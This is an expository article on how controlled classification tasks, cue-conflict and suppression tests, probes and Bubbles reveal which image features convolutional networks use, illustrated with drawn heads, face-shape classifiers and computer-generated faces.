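# Controlled classification tasks for studying what convolutional networks learn

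## What a controlled classification task is

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "round face". An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's rules by adjusting its internal numbers until it labels a set of examples correctly. There are often millions of these numbers, so it is hard to work out the rules from them. One way around this difficulty is a controlled classification task, an image classification task in which the experimenter knows or sets which image properties predict the label. The network's right and wrong answers then give evidence about which properties it uses.

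Classification tasks vary in how tightly they are controlled. Tio (2019), in *Face shape classification using Inception v3*, retrained a network to sort photographs of celebrities into heart, oblong, oval, round and square faces. The property that defines the labels is known, but hair and lighting are not controlled. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used stricter control. They generated images by computer, combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, for 100,000 images in all. They could then assemble a training set in which colour matched shape always, half the time or only by chance.

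### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image is a table of brightness values, and the basic operation on it is convolution. A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of numbers that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For an image I, a filter K and a constant b, the output at row i and column j is

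S(i, j) = b + Σₘ Σₙ I(i + m, j + n) · K(m, n)

where m and n run over the rows and columns of the filter. Mathematicians call this cross-correlation and reserve "convolution" for a version with the filter flipped, but the two become interchangeable once the network learns its filters, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016) note in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a case small enough to check by hand, with b = 0:

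```
image        filter      output
0 1 2        0 1         19 25
3 4 5        2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

The top-left output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. One step to the right, the sum is 1×0 + 2×1 + 4×2 + 5×3 = 25. The output has four entries because a 2 × 2 filter fits into a 3 × 3 image in four places.

This output is a feature map, a record of where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The filter (1, −1), one row high and two columns wide, subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On an image with a black band down the middle of a white field, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. Rotating the image by 90 degrees makes the output 0 everywhere, because the filter responds only to vertical edges. A convolutional layer has many filters and produces one feature map for each. Each filter in the next layer covers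 all of those maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one.

Two simpler operations usually follow a convolution. An activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling then shrinks the map. Max-pooling slides a window across the map and keeps the largest number at each position. For example, a 2 × 2 window moving over the 3 × 3 grid above leaves 4, 5, 7 and 8. If a pattern shifts by a pixel, the pooled map often stays the same.

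The receptive field of a unit (one entry in a feature map) is the region of the image that can affect its value. In the worked example it is 2 × 2 pixels. If a second layer applies another 2 × 2 filter to the four outputs, its single result depends on all nine pixels. Extra layers widen the field by steady steps and sub-sampling multiplies it, according to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). The field also limits how large a feature the unit can extract, and *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) bases a method for designing networks on this limit. The limit matters for any task about shape, because a field a few pixels wide can cover a patch of hair colour but not the outline of a whole head. A network that classifies by outline must either combine edges over many layers or rely on a short stretch of the curve.

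A convolutional network ends in an ordinary classifier. One example is LeNet, a network from the 1990s for reading handwritten digits. In the textbook's version, a convolution turns a 28 × 28 image into six feature maps, which pooling reduces to 14 × 14. A second convolution produces sixteen 10 × 10 maps, which pooling reduces to 5 × 5, leaving 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 numbers. Three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, reduce the 400 numbers to 120, then 84, then 10, one score for each digit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the most probable digit is the label. All the intermediate numbers, from the first feature map to the last hidden layer, are called activations.

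Gradient descent sets the filters and the other weights, which start at random values. Each training step measures the error of the output, computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The textbook demonstrates this with the edge filter, starting from two random numbers and using the correct edge map as the target. The squared error was 19.3 after two steps and 0.38 after ten, when the filter was (1.05, −0.92), close to the (1, −1) that had produced the target.

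In a classification task, the label is the only training target, and the network is not given an edge map to reproduce. Training propagates the error in the predicted label back through every layer to adjust the filters, and any set of filters that lowers this error is acceptable.

### Why accuracy does not identify the feature

A feature is a property of the image, such as outline, texture or colour, that a network may compute and use. A cue is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset. Most datasets contain several cues to the same label, and the training error does not distinguish between them.

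Held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on images kept out of training, does not show which rule a network has learned. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Each image showed a star or a moon. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels or by location, and all three rules would also work on held-out images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between object and location, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned to classify by location.

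That network was fully connected throughout. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the design of a convolutional network would prevent this particular shortcut, but this is true only if the network discards position before its classifier. Although a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, LeNet's classifier receives a separate number for each position in the final maps, so it can weight the top right differently from the top left.

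Location in the star and moon images is a shortcut, a cue that works on the training data but is not the one the task was meant to teach. Shortcuts also occur in data where nobody planted them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by snow. For a researcher who wants to know whether a network can detect pneumonia, the metal token is a confound, an unintended property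 that correlates with the label and could explain the network's accuracy. The two terms often apply to the same property, but "confound" concerns what the researcher may conclude, while "shortcut" concerns what the network may have learned.

Before training, an experimenter who controls the images can make a property occur equally often with every label, so that using it cannot improve accuracy. After training, the experimenter can test the network on images in which cues that occurred together during training appear separately. Photographs rarely allow either to be done precisely, because moving a cow from a meadow to a beach also changes the light and colours around it.

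### Drawn heads: an invented example

Suppose a researcher draws simple heads in two classes, A and B. Every A head has a round outline and dark hair, and every B head has a long outline and light hair, so each cue predicts the label perfectly. Suppose also that a network trained on these drawings labels 98% of held-out drawings correctly. It could have reached that accuracy by using the outline, the hair or any mixture of the two.

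The researcher first runs a conflict test on 200 images in which the two cues indicate different labels. Half show round heads with light hair, and half show long heads with dark hair. The network gives the label that fits the outline for 170 images and the label that fits the hair for 30. Its preference for the outline is therefore 170 / (170 + 30) = 85%, with a sampling error of about ±5 percentage points. The test uses equal numbers of both kinds so that a network that always answers A would score 50% and not be mistaken for one that follows the outline.

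The next test, a suppression test, uses images with one cue missing. Accuracy is 95% with only the hair removed and 90% with only the outline masked, compared with 50% for guessing. Reliance on a cue is how far accuracy falls without it, so reliance is 3 points for the hair and 8 for the outline. Both losses are small because the network can use either cue when the other is missing. The hair is a more effective cue than the conflict test alone might suggest, since the network still classifies 90% of the heads correctly without the outline. Removing both cues at once checks for others. If accuracy stays well above 50%, the drawings contain a third cue that the researcher has overlooked, perhaps the width of the neck.

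Finally, the researcher tests whether hair colour is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the network's activations. The heads for this test must include all four combinations of outline and hair colour, because on the original drawings a probe could score well on hair colour by using the outline. Suppose the probe gets the hair colour right 90% of the time.

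A simple mechanism reproduces all of these figures. The network computes an outline score and a hair score, adds them, and answers A if the sum is positive. On A heads the outline score averages 1.65, with a standard deviation of 1, and the hair score averages 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.41; on B heads the averages are negative. The two scores are independent and normally distributed. In a conflict image their averages have opposite signs, so the sum favours the outline's class by 1.65 − 0.53 = 1.12 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.41²) = 1.08. Because the sum is also normally distributed, the network chooses the outline's class 85% of the time.

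Now change one thing, the weight by which the final layer multiplies the hair score before adding it:

| Weight on hair | Ordinary images | Conflict images that follow the outline | Hair removed | Outline masked | Probe for hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 98% | 85% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 52% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the weight on hair from 1 to 3 leaves both suppression results unchanged but lowers the preference for the outline from 85% to about 52%. Tripling the hair score also triples its scatter, so hair alone is exactly as dependable as before, but its larger score now outweighs the outline in about half of the conflicts. At a weight of 0, hair affects no answers, yet the probe, which reads the activations before the final layer, still recovers it 90% of the time. Preference, reliance and decodability are therefore separate properties,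 and measuring one does not determine the others.

Work on real networks supports this. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network may follow a cue in conflict images because it is more salient, even if it is no more predictive, and may still depend heavily on the cue it doesn't follow. In tasks with more than two labels, the preference score has another weakness, because it leaves out answers that fit neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% of answers correct by shape and 2% by texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

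A fall in accuracy after suppression reflects both the network's reliance on the cue and the amount of useful information the alteration destroyed, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A mask over the outline of a drawn head may also hide some hair, in which case part of the 8 points comes from hiding the hair. Comparing the 8 points with the 3 is fair only if the two alterations destroy similar amounts of useful information.

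Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet before they had trained it. The network had random weights and no task for which to use colour, but colour was still decodable because convolution preserves much of the information in the image.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a study of language models, treats extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an apparent exception on a counting task in vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. In the middle layers, activations at the patches containing objects affected the answer, although a probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layer, the probe decoded the count well from those patches, but they no longer affected the answer. These results probably don't contradict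 the necessary condition, because a single patch holds only its share of the count, while the condition concerns everything the network has available. A failed probe at one place is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

To test whether a network uses information that a probe can read, researchers intervene by changing the input or the activations and then checking the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls this the appropriate test of use. Removing the hair was an intervention on the input, and changing the activations that carry hair colour would be an intervention inside the network.

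Heat maps estimate how much each region of an image contributes to the output. On a drawn head, the hair borders the outline, so a bright band along the top of the skull could reflect either cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that the methods behind such maps can also miss sensitivity to geometric transformations.

| Question | Method | What the researcher does |
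|---|---|---|
| Which cue does the network follow when two disagree? (preference) | Conflict test | Counts the answers that fit each cue |
| How much accuracy depends on a cue? (reliance) | Suppression test | Removes or weakens the cue and measures the loss |
| Which parts of the image contributed to this output? | Heat map | Scores each region by its estimated contribution |
| Can a simple classifier read the feature from the activations? (decodability) | Probe | Trains the classifier and tests it on new images |
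| Does the output change when the feature changes? | Intervention | Alters the input or the activations and compares outputs |

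## Sorting photographs of faces by shape

Stylists sort faces by shape to recommend glasses and haircuts. Tio collected working definitions of the five usual categories. A heart-shaped face has a wide forehead and cheekbones that taper to a narrow chin, often with a V-shaped hairline (a widow's peak). An oblong face is longer than it is wide. An oval face is curved and about one and a half times as long as it is wide, while a round face is about as long as it is wide. A square face has an angular jaw and a forehead almost as wide as the cheekbones and jaw.

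These definitions overlap. A face with oval proportions is longer than it is wide, which is all that "oblong" requires, and it may also have an angular jaw. The heart shape depends partly on the hairline, so even an ideal classifier might use hair as evidence. Stylists also have no agreed way to measure face shape.

### How far people agree on the labels

Tio looked up face shapes on 21 websites and found 263 female celebrities with at least one cited shape. Of the 117 with two or more citations, 62 had conflicting ones. This somewhat overstates how often any two websites disagree, because one differing site among many creates a conflict. However, only 24 celebrities had the same shape in three or more articles. His dataset needed 17 or 18 people for each shape, at least 85 in all, so most of its labels must come from one or two citations or from a choice between conflicting ones.

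Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, measured agreement more directly. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs that a labelling company marked true or false for 40 attributes, including "oval face". Two annotators independently relabelled 1,000 of the photographs. They disagreed about "oval face" on 466 of them, close to the 500 expected if both had tossed coins, but disagreed about eyeglasses on only 3.

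The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same photograph of a face, edited differently. The company had labelled one copy oval and the other not oval in 535 of these pairs. Random labels with the same share of ovals would have conflicted in about 1,850. The company's labels are therefore more consistent than the new annotators' judgements, perhaps because its staff followed a rule that the annotators lacked or because one person often labelled both copies.

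A network that matched 96% of the labels on photographs of people it had not seen in training would agree with the labellers far more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. This could happen if one labeller consistently applied their own rule and the network learned it. If the test photographs show people from the training set, the network may instead have recognised those people.

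### Tio's experiment

Tio's dataset contained 500 photographs, 100 for each shape, with 5 or 10 of each celebrity. He accepted only front-facing pictures with a visible hairline and little hair over the face, and he rotated tilted ones by hand. Because the network resizes every input to a square, he padded the sides of the photographs with white to preserve the proportions of the faces.

He used Inception v3, a network that Google had trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. He kept all its filters and retrained only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of 2,048 activations for each class and applies softmax. The retrained layer was in effect a probe, so the experiment tests whether face shape can be decoded from features the network had learned for recognising other things, such as animals and keyboards. It can't show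 what a convolutional network learns from face shapes, because the filters weren't trained on face-shape labels.

For comparison, Tio trained five other classifiers on 19 measurements of each face. A landmark detector placed 17 points along the face's contour, from one side around the chin to the other. A separate routine found the hairline by moving up from the nose until the colour changed. Three measurements were the ratios of face height to face width, jaw width to face width, and chin-to-mouth distance to jaw width. The other 16 were the angles of lines from the chin to the remaining contour points.

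The five classifiers had no access to hair colour or skin texture, so their results came from geometry alone. Their 19 measurements did not include the width of the forehead, which helps to define both heart-shaped and square faces.

Tio trained each classifier on 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 photographs and reported its accuracy on the training photographs and its "overall accuracy" on all 500. Inception scored 97.8% to 100% on the training photographs and 84.4% to 97.8% overall. No landmark classifier exceeded 64.6% overall.

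The near-perfect training scores are weak evidence because, with 2,048 activations per photograph and at most 500 photographs, weighted sums can generally fit any set of labels, even random ones. Weighted sums of nineteen measurements are much less able to do this.

### Separating training photographs from the rest

Overall accuracy includes the photographs used for training. With 400 training photographs, Inception classified 84.4% of all 500 correctly, or 422, and 98.7% of the training photographs, or 395. This leaves 27 correct out of the other 100. Tio does not report held-out accuracy, but the same subtraction gives it for every classifier:

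| Classifier | 100 training photographs | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, last layer retrained | 81% | 74% | 62.5% | 27% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 48% | 52% | 54% | 62% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 42% | 44% | 52.5% | 57% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 41% | 44% | 44.5% | 48% |
| Small neural network | 31% | 38% | 40.5% | 41% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.5% | 44% | 47% | 51% |

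With five equal classes, guessing would score 20%. More training data should normally raise held-out accuracy, as it does for all five landmark classifiers. Inception's accuracy instead falls to a level that is barely distinguishable from guessing in a sample of 100 photographs. The drop suggests a fault in the split or the reporting.

Repeated people in the dataset would not explain the fall in accuracy. Suppose Tio chose the training photographs at random and a celebrity has five photographs in the dataset. If one is held out, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 59% for a set of 100 and nearly 100% for a set of 400. If the network were recognising people, its accuracy should therefore have risen with the larger set.

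Inception made about 76, 77, 75 and 73 mistakes outside the training set, although the number of photographs there shrank from 400 to 100. This would happen if each larger training set extended the smaller one and nearly all the mistakes fell in the last hundred photographs, but then the network must have classified almost everything else correctly after training on only 100 photographs, which is hard to believe. Linear discriminant analysis got about 62% of its last hundred right, which also counts against this explanation, although Tio does not state whether all the classifiers shared one split. He may instead have scored much the same trained network several times by mistake, but the published tables don't contain enough information to tell.

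Tio's results would be no easier to explain if the training accuracy covered only 80% of the photographs. Hidayat, Astuti and colleagues (2023), in *Grouping of Image Patterns Using Inceptionv3 for Face Shape Classification*, retrained the same layer with a script that set aside 10% of the photographs for testing and 10% for checks during training. Tio may have done the same. In that case, accuracy on photographs outside the training set would fall from 82% to 59% as the set grew to 400, then rise to 98% at 500.

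Tio warned that the dataset was too small to show much about performance on other photographs. His results do not support a firm estimate of how well Inception's features predict face shape.

### Frozen filters and retrained filters

Grd, Tomičić and Barčić (2024), in *Transfer Learning with EfficientNetV2S for Automatic Face Shape Classification*, reported 96.32% accuracy on a public dataset of female celebrities. They started from EfficientNetV2S, another network pretrained on ImageNet. A developer rebuilt their system with 4,998 photographs and reported the results in a blog post, *Face shape classification*. Test accuracy was 52.8% with all the filters frozen and only a new last layer trained, 90.3% after the developer also trained the final stage of the network, and 97.4% with the last two stages trained.

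*Klasifikasi Bentuk Wajah Menggunakan Algoritma CNN Dengan Arsitektur Densenet-201* (Hasanah and Irsyad, 2026) reports lower scores with a different network, DenseNet-201. Hasanah and Irsyad kept the layers trained on ImageNet and trained a new classifier on top, using a public dataset of 5,000 photographs. Across eight training settings, accuracy on 1,000 test photographs ranged from 31% to 42%.

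Features learned from ImageNet therefore carry information about the face-shape label, but in these two experiments a classifier on top could extract only a modest amount of it. The developer's system gained much of its final accuracy after its filters had changed. In those later stages, unlike in Tio's experiment, the network learned from face-shape labels, but the results don't show which cues it learned.

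Tio's implied 81% from 100 training photographs looks high compared with the developer's 52.8% from about 3,200. The difference may be partly due to his insistence on front-facing photographs and partly to some celebrities appearing more than once.

The landmark classifiers also look stronger in later work. *A Comparative Study of Different Face Shape Classification Techniques* compared six classifiers that used only distance ratios and angles measured from around 5,000 celebrity photographs. The best reached 82% overall accuracy. If "overall" means what it does in Tio's tables, this figure includes training photographs, which inflate it. The result still suggests that the labels follow facial geometry fairly closely and that a network could learn to use the outline.

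### Recognising the person instead of the shape

Tio assigned each celebrity one face shape, so all her photographs have the same label. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, her identity is a confound, because a network can classify the test photographs by recognising her. This leakage is more severe when edited copies of a single photograph are in both sets, because the network need only recognise the picture.

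This second leak probably affects *IdentiFace* (Rabea, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a system that recognises people and estimates their gender, emotion and face shape. It uses a shortened version of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. The face-shape photographs came from a public dataset of female celebrities. There were 487 after preprocessing, and mirroring and small rotations increased this to 2,922. The network reached 88.03% accuracy on five shapes and 94.03% when the task was reduced to oblong, square and round faces.

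Rabea and colleagues appear to have made the altered copies before they separated the test set. A score of 88.03% matches 515 correct out of 585, which is a fifth of the 2,922 images, rounded up. Similarly, 94.03% matches 331 out of 352, a fifth of the 1,758 images in the three classes, rounded up. No whole number of correct answers gives either score on a fifth of the original photographs. If they split the full set of images at random, the chance that a test image had no version of the same photograph in the training set was about 1 in 3,000. The reported accuracies would then partly measure memory for particular photographs.

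For the emotion task, Rabea and colleagues put different people in the training and test sets so that the network would learn expressions rather than faces. They don't describe doing this for face shape. The developer's blog post also describes the altered copies before the split. It doesn't mention keeping all copies of a photograph, or all photographs of a person, in the same set, so the 97.4% may have the same problem.

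The damage from leakage varies with the task. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that 2,009 of the people in LFW (about 47%), a standard test of face recognition, also appear in a widely used training set. They trained six recognition systems with and without the shared people. After they corrected split identities in the training data, the overlap raised average accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points.

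Leakage may still be harmful in face-shape classification despite that result. The recognition systems had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, and having seen one of the people before is not enough to decide that. In a face-shape dataset, however, a network that recognises a person from the training photographs can give the correct label from that alone.

Researchers can test for this confound by splitting the dataset by person, with all of a celebrity's photographs on the same side, and comparing the accuracy with that of a random split. CelebA's recommended split already separates people. A researcher could also give each celebrity a random face-shape label, retrain the network and test it on new photographs of the same celebrities. The labels would no longer follow face shape, so accuracy reliably above the 20% expected by chance would show how well the network can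 do by recognising people. Nobody seems to have published either test for the five face shapes, so heavy reliance on identity remains a hypothesis.

### Hair, pose and framing

Hair could predict face shape in two ways. A widow's peak is part of the usual description of a heart-shaped face. Stylists also choose haircuts to suit a face shape, so celebrities with the same shape may tend to have similar haircuts. Nobody appears to have tested the second possibility.

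Hidayat and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant detail by converting 747 photographs into line drawings, using a method that marks sharp changes in brightness. The retrained network classified 692 of them correctly, or 92.65%. The researchers tested the network on the same dataset they had used for training, so this is not held-out accuracy.

The drawings had no colour or shading but still showed the edges of the hair. Hidayat and colleagues suspected that the network confused heart-shaped and oblong faces that had similar hairstyles. Its most common error was classifying a heart-shaped face as round, which happened 9 times in 150. In the examples they examined, both the misclassified faces and the round ones had two parallel lines at the chin, which the researchers attributed to a double chin.

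They did not test either explanation. To test the one about chin lines, a researcher could erase the second chin line from the misclassified drawings and see whether the answer changes to "heart". To test the one about hair, a researcher could swap hairstyles between classes without changing the faces, then count how many answers follow the hair and how many follow the face, as in the conflict test on drawn heads.

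Reducing each photograph to a silhouette of the face would test several confounds at once. The silhouette should follow the landmark contour, because one cut along the visible edge of the face would preserve the shape of the hair. A network trained on photographs may do badly on silhouettes because they look unfamiliar, so the researcher should also train a second network on silhouettes alone to measure how well the outline predicts the label. If the second network does well and the first does badly, the outline is a usable cue, but the first network has not learned to classify by the outline alone.

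Pose matters because raising or lowering the chin changes the apparent height of the face. If photographs in one class tend to have a particular pose, the network could also use pose to classify them. Hasanah and Irsyad came closest to a test of pose. After their best result of 42%, they noticed that the network often failed on faces turned to one side and on dark photographs. They kept only front-facing photographs, retrained the network and reported 89%.

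Pose may explain much of that improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Hasanah and Irsyad do not say how many photographs remained or how they split them. They chose the new criterion after examining the failures, and their selection may also have removed blurred or dark pictures. A cleaner test would be to first score the original network on only the front-facing photographs among its 1,000 test images, then on photographs of the same person in several poses. The label should stay the same as the head turns, so a systematic change in the network's answers would show that it is sensitive to pose.

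Cropping and padding can also carry information about the label. If Tio cropped a long face tightly, for example, the photograph needed wide white strips at the sides to become square, and the network could estimate the face's proportions from the strips alone. This hypothesis is also untested. A researcher could check it with a version of background-only classification, replacing every face with a grey rectangle and leaving the padding in place. Accuracy above 20% would show that the network can use the padding to predict the label. Varying the padding at random during training would remove this information.

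Without padding, resizing a rectangular photograph to a square stretches the face and changes its height-to-width ratio, which helps to define at least three of the five classes.

Nabil, Rady and colleagues (2021), in *A Preprocessing Approach to Improve the Performance of Inception v3-based Face Shape*, straightened, cropped, resized and normalised photographs before retraining Inception, and reported 94.3% test accuracy with all four steps combined. To learn whether framing contributed to the improvement, they would need to omit one step at a time and test on the same people.

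### What the errors suggest

Rabea and colleagues reported precision and recall for each face shape. Recall is the share of faces with a given shape that the network identifies, and precision is the share of its answers for that shape that are correct. Heart-shaped faces had the lowest recall, at 81%, and oval faces had the lowest precision, at 82%. Square faces had the highest recall, at 95%.

The researchers attributed the network's confusions to overlap between similar classes. Their reduced task omitted heart and oval, the two hardest shapes. The five-class network already had an average recall of about 91% on the other three, so nearly half of the improvement from 88% to 94% comes from leaving out difficult faces. The rest fits their explanation, since the network had fewer similar classes to choose between.

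Other classifiers also have difficulty with oval faces. Before Hasanah and Irsyad selected front-facing photographs, their DenseNet classifier identified only 18% of oval faces and 20% of heart-shaped ones. It identified 79% of square faces, but mainly because it labeled so many faces "square", and only a third of those labels were correct. *Sistem Klasifikasi Bentuk Wajah Menggunakan EfficientNet-B4 untuk Rekomendasi Gaya Rambut Berbasis Web* reports 93.52% test accuracy with another network, but it also found the most errors among oval and oblong faces.

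An oval face is between round and oblong in its proportions, so a network that estimates height and width would be expected to make these errors. Unreliable labels would also produce them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need several people to judge each photograph. If the network still made many errors on faces that everyone agreed were oval, label noise could not be the main cause. When Rabea and colleagues compared their network's answers with those of well-known face-shape websites, each website gave a different prediction.

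Some of the highest scores are hard to interpret even as measures of accuracy. *light weight face shape classifier real time applications* (2022) reports 98.8% accuracy and a recall of 0.782 for the same five-class task. Average recall and accuracy are equal when all classes have the same number of images, so the two figures probably come from different sets of images. The 98.8% may be training accuracy.

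As of October 2026, there appears to be no published analysis of which facial regions these classifiers use. Heat maps would be a start, but as with the drawn heads, it would be hard to separate the effect of hair from that of outline. Changing the hair while holding the outline fixed, or the reverse, would be more informative. This is hard to do convincingly with celebrity photographs but easier with faces from a generative model.

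## Computer-generated faces with known properties

A 3D generative face model is a program that builds a face from a list of numbers and renders it as a picture. An experimenter can raise the face's age or move the light without changing anything else. The labels can also be exact, because the program records which numbers produced each picture.

### How the model builds a face

Most of the experiments below use a model from the University of Glasgow. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, describe a version built from 3D scans of 357 people. Each scan has a shape, which is the position in space of 4,735 points on the face, and a texture, which is a colour picture wrapped around that shape. A regression first estimates how shape depends on sex, age and ethnicity:

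S = XA + E

Each row of S holds one person's shape, and the same row of X holds that person's sex, age and ethnicity. A holds the average effects of these factors. E holds the residuals, which are how each person differs from the average for their group. The program then breaks the residuals into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns ordered by how much of the variation they account for.

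The program invents a person by giving every component a random weight and adding the weighted components to the average face for the chosen sex, age and ethnicity. It generates texture the same way. Keeping the weights and raising the age gives an older version of the same person. Expression is a separate setting, and the program applies head pose and lighting when it renders the picture.

### Learning to identify 2,000 invented people

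In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues (2018) used a Glasgow model to study how a network identifies people. They drew 500 random face morphologies and made male and female, White and East Asian versions of each, for 2,000 identities. They rendered each identity at three ages and with seven expressions, and varied the head and the lighting over five angles on each of two axes. This gives 2,000 × 3 × 7 × 5⁴ = 26.25 million images, which they round to 25 million.

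The researchers trained a ten-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output. They trained it on a random 60% of the images, which they enlarged by up to two times and shifted within the frame. The network identified the person correctly in 99% of the other 10.5 million images.

This test is easier than it sounds, because a random split of such a dense grid gives almost every test image close neighbours in the training set. Even an image at the extreme of every range has 11 neighbours that show the same person and differ only by one step of age or angle, or only in expression. The chance that none of the 11 was in the training set is about 1 in 24,000. The 99% therefore shows that the network can fill small gaps between images it has seen, but not that it can recognise a person from a new side.

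### Swapping pose and lighting between groups

To test larger gaps, Xu and colleagues divided the identities into two groups and trained the network on each group with its own expressions, head angles and lighting angles. In one version, they made these settings as different as possible between the groups. For example, the first group appeared at head angles of 15° and 30°, which show the left side of the face, and the second at −30°, −15° and 0°. They tested the network on each group with the other group's settings. Accuracy stayed high for new expressions but fell for new head angles and new lighting, and fell most when several of these changed together. The paper shows the accuracies only as a graph.

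In the other version, the groups had interleaved values. A network that had learned an identity at −15° and 15° was tested on that person at −30°, 0° and 30°. Accuracy fell only slightly, mostly on new expressions. Xu and colleagues note that people show a broadly similar pattern and also recognise faces less well from views far from those they have learned.

The larger fall in the first version could have two causes. The network may be unable to infer how a face looks from its other side. It may also have used head angle as a cue, since every training face that showed its left side belonged to the first group. If so, the swap was a conflict test between head angle and face, and the network would have chosen from the wrong thousand people.

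The published accuracies don't distinguish between these explanations, but the network's wrong answers might. If the network only failed to extrapolate, about half of its wrong answers should be people from the other group. A much higher share would suggest that it used pose as a cue. The interleaved version is some evidence against heavy use of pose, since head angle apparently identified the group there too. However, a 15° difference is harder to detect than the difference between left and right.

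### Coarse and fine detail

An image is a sum of patterns at different scales. Low spatial frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high ones carry fine detail such as the edge of an eyebrow. Xu and colleagues split the frontal view of each face into five frequency bands, each covering a twofold range, and tested the network with some bands missing.

The network identified every unaltered frontal face. Accuracy fell to 97% without the finest band and to 16% without the finest two. When the researchers removed one band at a time, accuracy fell more for coarser bands, and no single band was enough for the network to do well. They concluded that the network uses every band but relies more on the coarser ones. People identify faces mainly from a middle band, at about 8 to 16 cycles of light and dark across the width of the face.

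Some of these losses may come from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures. Enlarging a picture to twice its size leaves its finest band almost empty, so the network had probably trained on many faces with little detail in that band. This may be why it lost only 3 points. It had trained on fewer faces with two bands missing. Training a second network on blurred faces would show how much of the drop to 16% comes from unfamiliarity.

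### Finding useful regions with Bubbles

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method for finding which parts of an image people use to recognise it. The experimenter hides the image behind a mask with randomly placed holes, records whether the observer answers correctly, and repeats this with new holes thousands of times. If the observer does better when a pixel is visible, that pixel probably carries useful information. Researchers still use the method with people, for example in *The eyes are central to face detection* (Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues, 2026).

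Xu and colleagues applied Bubbles to their network. They separated each face into the five frequency bands, placed holes with soft edges at random in every band, and recombined whatever showed through. They used between 200 and 2,000 holes, in steps of 200, with 12,000 trials at each number, or 120,000 trials in all. For each pixel in each band, they then computed the mutual information between its visibility V (visible or hidden) and the response R (right or wrong):

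I(V; R) = Σᵥ Σᵣ p(v, r) log₂ [p(v, r) / (p(v) p(r))]

Here p(v, r) is the share of trials with a given combination of visibility and response, and p(v) and p(r) are the separate shares. Suppose a pixel is visible on half the trials, and the network is right on 70% of those and 50% of the rest. The mutual information is then 0.03 bits. It would be 0 if accuracy were the same either way, and 1 bit if the pixel's visibility determined whether the answer was right. Mutual information doesn't show whether visibility raises or lowers accuracy, so a pixel that lowered accuracy from 70% to 50% when visible would also score 0.03.

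A permutation test identified the pixels whose scores were too high to be due to chance. In the second-finest band, these pixels marked details of the eyebrows and nose. In the next band they marked the centre of the face, and in the two coarsest bands they marked the face as a whole. The finest band showed no clear features, which is consistent with the 97% accuracy achieved without it.

Xu and colleagues compared this result by eye with class activation maps, a type of heat map computed from the last convolutional layer. The two methods highlighted similar regions. The class activation map was only 7 × 7 cells before enlargement, so each cell covered about 37 × 37 pixels, and the map could not separate fine detail from coarse. The agreement is therefore good evidence about the general region but not about the eyebrows.

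Murray and Gold (2004) argue that Bubbles, by showing isolated fragments, often changes how a system behaves, and they report a task in which it drastically changed people's strategies. Gosselin and Schyns replied with a face-identification experiment in which strategies stayed roughly the same. In *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Murray and Gold object that this experiment used 400 to 700 very small holes, while earlier studies had used about 25 larger ones. They also point out that finding no change in one task cannot rule out changes in others.

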